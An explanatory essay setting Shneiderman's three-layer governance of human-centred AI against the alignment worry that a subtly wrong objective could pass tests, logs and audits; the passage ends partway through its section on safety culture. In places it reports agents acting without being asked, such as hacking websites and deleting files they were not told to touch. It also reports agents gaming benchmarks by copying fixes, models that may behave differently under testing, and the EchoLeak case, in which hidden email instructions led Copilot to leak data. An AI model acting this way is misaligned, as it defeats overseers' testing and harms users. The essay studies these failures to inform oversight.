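# Engineering practice, safety culture and independent oversight as a theory of AI safety

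## Human-centred AI, alignment research and the claim in dispute

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence that seeks both high automation and high human control, so that computers extend people's abilities rather than replace them. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and the founding director of its Human-Computer Interaction Lab. Since 2020 he has argued, as part of this approach, that AI can become safe much as civil aviation did, through sound engineering, organizations with a safety culture, and independent bodies that oversee the industry. Alignment research is a separate field concerned with how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and how to check that it does. Alignment researchers worry most about a kind of failure that Shneiderman's institutions might never notice.

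### Automation and control on separate axes

The approach grew out of an old argument about whether users or software should be in control. In 1997 Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that learn a user's interests and act on them without being asked. Shneiderman recalls in a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* that he wanted software that its users understand and direct.

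Engineers had long described this choice with a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the most influential one in 1978. Its ten levels run from 1, where the computer offers no help, through 5, where it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman replaced the single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture, previews it and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

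Shneiderman's pain-relief example covers each combination of low or high automation with low or high human control. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that picks doses from sensor readings adds automation, but the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes adds control but needs a lockout, typically of six to ten minutes, to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to set safe doses, and shows the patient why doses are limited. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these pumps and reviews their logs.

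He accepts full computer control for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act faster than any person could, provided they are extensively tested and then monitored in use. He also concedes that nobody has an objective measure of how much control or autonomy a design provides, and that people lose skill and attention when they seldom have to intervene.

Shneiderman wants AI products to be "supertools", which let people do things they could not do by themselves while they remain responsible for the outcome. Not everyone in his field accepts the metaphor. In an exchange partly reprinted in HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley agreed that current AI makes a poor teammate, but asked what capabilities a future system would need to become one. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial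 Intelligence (HCAI)*, treats that dispute as open and insists that people keep final authority either way. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, objects to the label "human-centred" because all AI involves human cognition, so the label rules nothing out. Guest proposes asking whether each technology displaces, enhances or replaces human mental work.

### Three layers of governance

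A company can build a good interface without testing the product behind it, and outsiders may never find out. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists fifteen recommendations for addressing this problem, five for each of three layers. The first layer is engineering practice in teams, such as testing software and keeping a log of what it did. The second is safety culture in organizations, where managers commit to safety and staff report failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The third is independent oversight, where outsiders such as auditors and insurers hold an industry to account.

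The 2020 list put government regulation inside the third layer. Shneiderman (2022) gave it a separate layer in the lecture slides *Human-Centered AI*, which make five recommendations to teams, five to organizations, four to industry and one to government. The total stayed at fifteen. The newer diagram makes it easier to see which measures an industry could adopt by itself and which need the force of law.

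Of the original layers, technical practices are meant to make a system reliable, open management to make it safe, and independent oversight to make it trustworthy. Shneiderman chose "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it.

Reliability, as engineers use the word, is the probability that a system does what its specification says for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can meet its specification every time and still do harm if the specification is wrong. In Shneiderman's scheme, a manager, a review board or an outside investigator is responsible for noticing the harm, tracing it to its cause and getting the design changed.

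### Where the harm is supposed to come from

The recommendations amount to a theory of safety because they rest on an account of what causes harm. In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman argues that a habit of designing for machine autonomy first led to stock-market flash crashes, deadly failures of autonomous missile systems in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Shneiderman's 2022 slides list three threats: malicious actors, bias and flawed software. On this view, harm comes from poor practice, weak organizations and missing accountability, and societies already have institutions that correct them.

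The 737 MAX fits the diagnosis closely. Its automatic flight-control function, MCAS, could push the nose down and depended on a single sensor. By Shneiderman's account, the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Relying on one sensor was an engineering mistake, and not telling pilots about the function was an organizational one. Investigators can find both in flight records and company documents, and a regulator can order the manufacturer to fix them.

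In this theory, systems become safer through that sequence of recording, investigating and redesigning. Shneiderman wants the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, and his model for oversight is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. Software that controls no machinery can go through the same cycle. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, estimated flu outbreaks from search queries. It worked for a while, then became inaccurate as people searched differently and the search algorithms changed. Health authorities' counts of actual flu cases revealed the error, and Google shut the project down.

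Shneiderman (2022) claims on his overview page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that the approach "will reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies". A year later, in notes that HCI International reprinted, he wrote that he had come to think it more realistic to seek safer systems than to promise fully safe ones. He told the technology site VentureBeat, for its article *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must*, that he wanted to avoid "the Chernobyl of AI" and that effort on safety has to rise with the risk. Chernobyl was a large disaster, but it was an industrial accident, the kind of event that the institutions he favours developed to deal with. In the abstract of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, Shneiderman (2020) presented the whole scheme as provisional, anticipating that some people would challenge the ideas and that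 quantitative and qualitative research would validate them.

### How training shapes an objective

Alignment researchers start instead from how developers make modern AI models. A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set the parameters to random values, then have the network predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in a vast body of text. They adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the word that actually came next, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

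The result continues text well but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers add a stage of feedback. In one common method, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r. It is fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for A gives a probability near one. Developers then adjust the main model until its answers tend to score high. For tasks such as programming, automatic tests of the code can replace the human judge.

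Developers write down a good deal in the course of this, including the guidance for the raters, the scoring rule and the tests. What they do not write down is the system's objective, in the sense of what its behaviour is in fact directed at. That comes out of the adjusted parameters, and engineers cannot read it off billions of numbers as they would read a line of code. (Talk of an objective here describes a pattern in behaviour. It does not require that the system has feelings or wishes.)

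Training also leaves room for more than one objective, because it acts on behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every case the developers try. Suppose a company trains a support assistant on customer ratings. An assistant that aims to solve customers' problems would earn high ratings, and so would one that aims to satisfy customers, as long as they are satisfied only when their problems are solved. The two objectives lead to different behaviour when a customer would be happy with a wrong answer, which would also earn a high rating. An objective is subtly wrong when it produces the intended behaviour in the situations people examined but different behaviour in others that matter.

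The objection to Shneiderman's theory is that its three layers work only on failures that someone can recognize in time to correct. A capable system with a subtly wrong objective could pass its tests, leave unremarkable logs and satisfy its auditors, so that no one would recognize the problem until the harm was done.

Human-centred researchers know that a system can be built for the wrong target. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos describes a project with his colleague Finale Doshi-Velez on a machine-learning system that suggested antidepressants for patients whom earlier drugs had not helped. It did not make the doctors more accurate. After several years the team realised that they were solving the wrong problem. The tool drew the doctors' attention away from the patient, who needed a stake in the treatment more than a slightly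 better drug. The team learned that people had picked the wrong target because the doctors could tell them. Alignment researchers worry about a system that pursues a target nobody picked, and whose users may have no complaint.

### What "capable" means in late 2026

Most of the machines in Shneiderman's 2020 examples do one job in one setting. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose, and developers increasingly run them as agents. A developer connects a language model to tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a command line, and gives it a task. The model acts, receives the result and acts again, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. Xu describes AI systems that can initiate actions and complete some tasks independently, but holds that complex or unfamiliar situations will still require people in the foreseeable future. Agents also sometimes take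 actions that nobody requested. Tucker (2026), in *AI Must Be Used for ‘Benefit of Humanity’*, mentions several incidents that year in which OpenAI's AI reportedly hacked, and tried to break into, government and university websites without being instructed to. These incidents show how far an agent's unrequested actions can reach, though they don't prove that failures stay hidden, since they came to light.

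A defender of human-centred AI can answer that nobody should build agents this way. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards is at level 7 or above on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. On Shneiderman's plane it combines high automation with low human control, which he reserves for tasks that are predictable or too fast for people, and open-ended work on the internet is neither. This answer seems right but incomplete, because more control helps only if the person who holds it can tell a good result from a bad one, and the objection is that they may not be able to.

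### A debate with few direct exchanges

The two groups have published few exchanges, and readers have to piece together part of the debate from works that do not cite each other. The magazine that ran Shneiderman's 2021 essay later printed responses to it under the title *Maintaining Control Over AI*. One response praises his case and discusses it alongside the OECD and G20 AI principles, so its contribution is about policy.

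In the very short paper *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) comes closer to a direct comment. He argues that alignment is just a type of human-centred computing, an existing academic field, and that alignment researchers should draw on its methods rather than reinvent them. But he means what he calls the more sensible kind of alignment, such as learning what users want or building models that can explain themselves. He sets aside the strand that came from people concerned with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and the objection to the three layers belongs largely to that strand.

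Other authors have tried to join the two literatures. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) divides the problem into agreement on what to produce, agreement on how to produce it, and help for the user in verifying and understanding the output. The third part bears directly on whether a failure is visible. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), a workshop proposal, lists several alignment workshops held at machine-learning conferences in 2024 and calls the voice of human-computer interaction researchers "notably absent". *Position* (2024), a review of work from both sides, points to a likely reason why researchers on each side have not addressed the other's concerns. Most of the studies it covers on how people collaborate with AI treat the AI as an assistant less capable than its user, an assumption the review says may not always hold.

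## Reliable software engineering in teams

Shneiderman's first layer is the work of the team that builds a system. He recommends five practices: a workflow suited to machine learning, verification and validation testing, bias testing, interfaces that explain the system's output, and audit trails. Most of these adapt older software engineering practices, and each helps the team find a fault, trace its cause and change the design.

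### One loan model, five practices

A bank might train a model on its past loans to estimate, from an application, the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank would approve applications above a certain score, and a loan officer could overrule the result.

Shneiderman asks machine-learning teams to put extra effort into finding out what users need and into collecting, cleaning and labelling data, using charts and statistics to reveal gaps and abnormal values. An analyst who plots loan applicants' incomes might find a tall spike at zero because one branch left the field blank and the database stored the blanks as zeros. A model trained on those records would learn that people with no income repay their loans quite reliably. The team recovers the missing figures, or marks them as missing, and retrains the model. Charts don't expose every gap, though. The bank has repayment records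 only for people it lent to, and an analyst has to understand how the data was collected to realise that the rejected applicants are absent.

Before release, the team tests the model on old loans that it held back from training and compares the predictions with what the borrowers did. A model's accuracy depends heavily on its training data, so Shneiderman wants many benchmark tests and a separate dataset for each context of use. At the bank, such tests might show that the model predicts well for salaried employees but badly for farmers, whose income arrives once or twice a year. The team can then add farm loans to the training data or send those applications straight to an officer. Research Features' summary of the recommendations adds usability tests with typical users and cites civil aviation's benchmark tests as an example to follow.

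Teams test for bias because a model can perform well on average but badly for one group. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers from each of two districts repaid in full, and a lending model would have refused 80 of them in one district and 160 in the other. It would turn away creditworthy people from the second district twice as often. The team would look for the input responsible, replace it and measure again. That input might be time at the current address, which counts against renters. Shneiderman recommends continuous review because the context of use shifts and earlier results may no longer hold.

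When software refuses an application and shows the reason on the screen, such as debts that are too high for the stated income, the applicant can spot a wrong figure and contest the refusal. The explanation also helps programmers find errors, because they can see which inputs led to the result.

An audit trail is a record of who did what and when in building and running a system. For each application, the bank would store the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold and anything the officer changed. If refusals jumped in March, an analyst could compare records from before and after the jump and find that a new online form was sending monthly income where the model expected annual income. The team would then correct the conversion, rerun every application since the change and add an automatic check. Without the records, the bank would know that refusals had risen but would struggle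 to find out why, or which applications it should reassess.

In all of these cases, somebody could compare the model with something, such as a borrower's repayments, another group's error rate or an applicant's knowledge of their own salary. The practices work well when such a comparison is possible, as it usually is for loans.

### Flight recorders for robots and agents

Shneiderman calls the audit trail a "flight data recorder for every robot". An aircraft's recorder continuously stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, in a casing that can survive a crash. Investigators use it to reconstruct an accident without relying on anyone's memory. Airlines can also use the data to study near misses and learn how crews avoided an accident.

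Ships and cars carry similar devices. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, connects these devices to traceability, the wider engineering requirement that an investigator be able to follow a system's behaviour back to a requirement or decision. Programmers' tools save every version of the code automatically, which should make software easy to trace, but teams tend to record their reasons for changing requirements in scattered notes, if at all. The exceptions are heavily regulated products such as medical devices and flight controls.

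A robot's record would naturally include sensor readings and motor commands, but a language-model agent acts through text and calls to other programs, so its record has to look different. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with an agent that reads an applicant's documents, queries credit agencies and prepares a decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests that an agent processing a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of calls to other programs, spread over several sub-agents.

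In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) make the most literal attempt at a flight recorder for this kind of system. They argue that agents fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions rather than a single wrong answer, and their design stores eight things about each action. The right-hand column applies them to a letter from the bank's agent.

| Field | What the recorder stores | Example |
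|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Send the applicant a refusal |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the proposal, and their verdicts | Refusals need an officer's approval |
| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and when | The officer's name, the summary on screen, 14:02 |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The call to the mail system, with the full letter |
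| Effects | What changed as a result | The mail system's confirmation |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results behind the action | Two payslips and a credit report |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools | The release installed that week |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | The main agent's request to a letter-writing sub-agent |

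A company under investigation may have a motive to rewrite such a record, so the design makes tampering detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string that changes if the data changes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who later edits or removes an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The system also periodically publishes a hash covering a batch of entries to a public blockchain, where the company cannot replace it. In tests with synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, and it added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

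Replaying an agent's run is also harder than replaying a flight. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder, notes that model providers can change their models without notice. Running the agent again may then give a different result.

Researchers disagree about whether to record an agent's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and suppliers may forbid customers from logging it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep it. They sort the causes of an incident into flaws in the system, such as bad training data; conditions around it, such as a web page with malicious instructions; and errors in how the agent handled the task, such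 as overlooking a document. The chain of thought can help an investigator identify all three kinds of cause, while the user's prompt alone helps only with the conditions.

Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details needed to explain how and why the agent complied. The agent may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have distinguished the two and complied anyway, and these faults need different fixes.

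In this dispute, Ezell and colleagues seem to have the better argument about serious incidents, though their evidence is weaker than a flight recorder's because, as they acknowledge, a chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators of agent incidents in 2026 worked from logs of this kind. Even a complete log records only what an agent did and what text it produced, so investigators still have to infer the agent's objective.

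An agent's log may also go unread. Investigators read a flight recorder because an aircraft has crashed, but nobody has a particular reason to read the log of an agent whose work looks fine. One long task can produce more than a hundred thousand tokens (fragments of words), most of them irrelevant to any given fault. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) still lists automatic detection of security incidents as an open research problem.

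Routinely reading records turns up faults that nobody reported. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from agent benchmarks and collected examples from other evaluators. Some coding agents had passed by copying the fix from the project's version history instead of working it out. Some customer-service agents had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A bank could review a random sample of approved loans in the same way, provided its reviewers know how a loan should be handled.

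### What a clean test record proves

Testing looks like the most solid of the five practices, and for common faults it is. For rare ones, the mathematics is discouraging.

Suppose that a system fails on any given use with probability p, and that one use does not affect another. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician can ask which value of p would make such a record only 5% likely:

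(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

A team that runs 10,000 trials without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. For a bank with 1,000 applications a day, the same 10,000 trials would put the bound at roughly one failure every three days, which attentive staff might well catch.

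The bound holds only if the tests sample the conditions of use. Ten thousand applications from a boom year are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a recession, and testers who write their own cases tend to miss situations they didn't anticipate. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that cause failures. A model that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested would violate the condition entirely.

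Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

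Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which a team fixes each bug as it appears, plots how the failure rate falls and extends the curve to predict when the software will be good enough. They applied this to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in a million billion. By the fitted curve, a team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would alone take around 340,000 years.

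Engineers can have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result, but the gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm this independence for very rare failures. The same doubt applies when a bank uses a second AI model to check its loan agent, especially if both models learned from similar data.

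Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its targets. One of their results helps explain why. Someone who has seen a system run for a time t without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about even odds of running for another t without failing. A thousand hours of failure-free operation therefore supports modest confidence in the next thousand hours and almost none in the next million.

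According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Passengers still fly, and their safety depends on simple designs, disciplined development and decades of learning from incidents, as well as tests. A defender of Shneiderman can fairly say that he never proposed relying on testing alone.

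AI developers also have an advantage over the flight engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model, much faster than people would use it. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing a system that receives one input a day would take about 1.3 years instead of a million if each test took a tenth of a second. But Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

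For an agent's open-ended work, judging the results probably takes more effort than running the trials, and is also error-prone. Kirgis and colleagues examined an airline customer-service benchmark and found that, because of faulty and ambiguous tasks, it had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeeded five times out of five. Other benchmarks overstate success. About half of the solutions that pass one widely used programming test would not satisfy the software's maintainers. The 3/n rule assumes that a tester can recognize every failure. If one failure in ten looks like a success, a record with no observed failures bounds only the rate of the recognizable ones.

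### When software meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties, and that an engineer can improve one without improving the other. Kroll and colleagues build on her work, pointing out that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because components that work correctly can still interact in harmful ways.

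One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on 3 December 1999. It was meant to descend on rocket engines, which its computer would shut off at touchdown, signalled by a sensor in each of its three legs. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software was already reading the sensors, though it was not yet supposed to act on them, and it stored the false signal. When it began to use the touchdown data about 40 metres up, the stored signal made it cut the engines. The lander would then have fallen and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

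That is the investigators' most probable explanation. They could not confirm it, because the lander sent no data during its descent, and they had to reconstruct the sequence from tests on the ground. (A flight recorder's worth is easy to see here.)

On this account nothing had broken, since brief false signals were normal for that kind of sensor. The written requirement told the programmers not to use the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. The engineers who wrote it did so partly to protect against false signals, but they did not mention them, and the programmers wrote code that followed the wording. A test of the legs and the software together could have exposed the mistake. The team ran one, but a wiring error kept the sensors from working properly, and after fixing it the team did not repeat the part in which the legs unfold.

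Engineers verify a system by checking whether the team built it as specified, and validate it by checking whether the team specified the right system. The lander's software could pass verification against its requirements but would have failed validation under realistic conditions. More reliable software would not have helped, since a computer that followed the same requirement perfectly would have shut off the engines every time it received the false signal.

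Kroll and colleagues warn that validation can miss problems because engineers do it under conditions they have anticipated. The lander's engineers knew about the legs and the sensors separately but missed the combination.

### How far validation reaches objectives

Validation already partly addresses the alignment researchers' problem, because it is how a team discovers that it asked for the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health organizations used to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the model to predict each patient's healthcare costs. Cost was a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want. The model underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions.

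The model could have predicted costs very accurately and still been unfair. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 by comparing its scores with direct measures of the patients' health. The remedy was then fairly clear, since a developer can train the model on a better target. The bank might similarly find that its model favours customers who pay large penalty fees before they repay.

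These are in a sense wrong objectives, and ordinary engineering can find them. This was possible in the health case because the developers had chosen the target themselves, so a critic could read it and object, and because other people had an independent measure of what mattered and could check the model against it.

A validation team has less to examine in a language model. It can challenge the scoring rules and the instructions to raters, but the objective the model learned in training is not written down anywhere. Wider testing is useful because it rules out some possible objectives, but it does not establish what the system will do in situations nobody tested.

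Kroll and colleagues would object to this framing. They treat alignment, like benchmarks and safety filters, as work on one component, and hold that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organizations and machines. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" as a distraction from present harms. They are right that a well-aligned agent can be part of a dangerous system, since a careless bank could still give it the wrong records or ignore its warnings. But even a careful bank might not be able to make up for an agent with the wrong objective, because its staff would first have to discover that the objective was wrong.

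### Whether developers follow the practices

The available evidence suggests that teams use these practices unevenly. According to Kroll and colleagues, many machine-learning teams abandoned requirements engineering, which means finding out and writing down what a system must do, because they thought machine learning was an entirely new kind of software. This undermines the other practices, because a team without written requirements has no specification to verify the system against or trace faults back to.

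Logging has advanced further, though with gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs. Most logging methods capture inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer capture the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A bank's log might therefore contain every step of a payment without showing whether the agent had authority to make it. Some tools reconstruct the missing reasoning from inputs and outputs, but an investigator who relies on these reconstructions is relying on guesses.

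Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept logs of inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These arrangements protect privacy, but an investigator who learns of a slow-moving fault after several months may find no record of how it began.

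Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% said they had a mature governance model for them. These figures are self-reported, and governance covers much more than engineering. The evidence suggests that practice is patchy, but none of these sources measures how many teams test for bias or keep an adequate audit trail.

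Critics have told Shneiderman that AI moves too fast for such practices and that most teams don't have the resources for them. He replies that companies now release partly tested software, and that their products would be safer and more reliable if they stopped. He admits that audit trails take effort at the start, but thinks it is reasonable, based on other industries, to expect that fewer failures and injuries and lower costs will make up for it. According to Research Features, he thinks the changes will take decades to spread.

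The practice of large internet companies gives his view some support. In site reliability engineering, which Kroll and colleagues discuss at length, each service has an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure such as minutes offline. If a team uses up the budget, it holds back new features until the service is stable again. Managers can override this rule, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. Companies that move very fast have kept this up for years because outages lose them customers and money.

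Recording also adds little overhead, judging by measurements from Bindschaedler and colleagues. The main expense is staff, who have to read the logs, investigate anything odd and delay a release if they find a problem. A company has good reason to fund this work when it bears the losses from failure itself, but less reason when others bear them. A wrongly refused loan, for example, harms the applicant much more than the bank, which may never learn that it made a mistake.

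## Safety culture in organizations

A log or a failed test prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and acting usually takes an organization's time or money. Shneiderman's second layer concerns the habits, incentives and authority that determine whether people speak up about a safety problem and whether anyone with power responds.

### A term that came out of Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its first report on the Chernobyl disaster, but left its meaning open. The group later defined it, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. By 2016 the agency had widened the wording from nuclear plants to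 protection and safety in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection.

The reactor at Chernobyl had rods that slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Because of a design fault, inserting the rods from their fully raised position could briefly speed the reaction up. In 1986 the IAEA's advisory group relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators for almost everything. When the group reviewed the accident again in 1992, it found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule, and that inserting the rods had probably helped to destroy the reactor. Engineers had discovered the fault at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody corrected the rods, took other precautions or made sure that the other plants understood the danger. The group concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout Soviet nuclear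 design, operation and regulation.

The same investigation helps show how safety culture differs from compliance. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system for a test, with the chief engineer's approval. The advisers thought switching it off had made no difference to the accident, but they still counted it as a sign of poor culture because the system stayed off much longer than necessary while the reactor ran at half power. Under the IAEA's 1991 definition, safety culture likewise requires more than good practices that people apply mechanically.

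A manager may sincerely care about safety and still leave staff without enough time, training or authority to act. In a foreword for the IAEA (2002), its director general Mohamed ElBaradei called engineered safeguards and formal management systems essential, but thought winning the workforce's commitment was equally important. The advisory group expected every manager to respond to its description of safety culture by saying that the plant already did all this. It therefore added questions that are harder to dismiss, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available.

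Researchers have never agreed on what "safety culture" covers. *The nature of safety culture* (Guldenmund, 2000) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on its causes, content or consequences after 20 years of work. *Returning to the roots of culture* (Edwards, Davey and Armstrong, 2013) still described the disagreement as a barrier to progress.

Safety culture is also difficult to measure. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) uses organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's model, which distinguishes what an observer can see, what members say they value, and the assumptions they share without noticing. Members can't report these assumptions directly, so a survey in which nearly everyone agrees that safety comes first shows only what people say they value. A published safety policy has much the same limitation. An outsider would probably learn more from what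 the company did the last time a safety concern threatened a deadline.

### Shneiderman's five practices

Suppose an AI company plans to release an agent on Friday. On Wednesday, a tester notices that in one of several hundred runs, the agent deleted files it hadn't been told to touch and then completed its task correctly. The release criteria don't mention deleted files, so the run counts as a pass.

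Whether a tester mentions a safety concern depends partly on the company's leaders. Shneiderman wants leaders to restate their commitment to safety often and to deal openly with failures. Staff will discount these statements if the company rewards only speed, which is why the IAEA advises against basing incentives on production alone. A tester is less likely to speak up if the last person who delayed a release lost a promotion.

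The tester also has to recognize the deletion as a problem. Shneiderman recommends putting safety into job descriptions, hiring experienced safety specialists and rehearsing failures so that people can recover from them quickly. The IAEA says training should explain the consequences of mistakes as well as the procedure. A tester who knows only the pass mark would record a pass despite the deletion.

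The deletion harmed nobody, so it is a near miss, and Shneiderman wants organizations to report near misses as extensively as failures. A near miss lets the company study a fault that might later destroy a customer's records. But people conceal their mistakes if reports lead to punishment. The IAEA says managers should treat errors mainly as experience to learn from, while still disciplining people for gross negligence and repeated deficiency.

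A product manager who wants to ship on Friday could still keep her report from going any further. An internal review board gives it another audience. Shneiderman suggests monthly meetings, modelled on those in hospitals, with managers, staff and others who bring different perspectives. Such a board might connect her report with two similar ones from other teams. However, it would need the authority to delay the release. Kroll and colleagues name safety reviews without a veto as a typical weakness of AI companies.

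The last practice is to follow industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. A standard makes it harder for a company to decide at the last minute that deleting files is acceptable. If competitors follow the same standard, delay also puts the company at less of a disadvantage. But committees write standards slowly, and one written before agents existed may not cover actions an agent takes without being asked.

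Sceptics have told Shneiderman that schedules, budgets and competition will make any commitment to safety modest and short-lived. He proposes annual safety reports that use standard measures and are checked by independent overseers. He accepts that organizations may need years to mature.

### Evidence from intensive care

Some of the best-known measurements come from hospitals. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that tried to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors and nurses adopted five procedures, including washing their hands and promptly removing unneeded catheters. A checklist reminded doctors of the steps, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. The units also ran a programme to improve their safety culture.

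Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Sixteen to eighteen months after it began, they averaged 1.4. The researchers had no control group, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the project, let alone from its cultural part.

A later English programme, Matching Michigan, allowed a better comparison because groups of hospitals joined at different times. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But the decline did not speed up after staff were trained, which suggests that much of it was part of a wider trend.

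Hospitals became safer, and a culture in which a nurse can stop a doctor plausibly helped, but these studies don't isolate its effect. The problem was also unusually easy to monitor, because a nurse could see which step a doctor had skipped and a laboratory could confirm an infection within days.

### How much culture can do

Researchers have long disagreed about whether any organization can reliably prevent accidents in very complex systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will occasionally happen in systems where parts interact in ways nobody anticipates and one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, however carefully people work. Extra safety devices may even make things worse, since they add parts that can interact.

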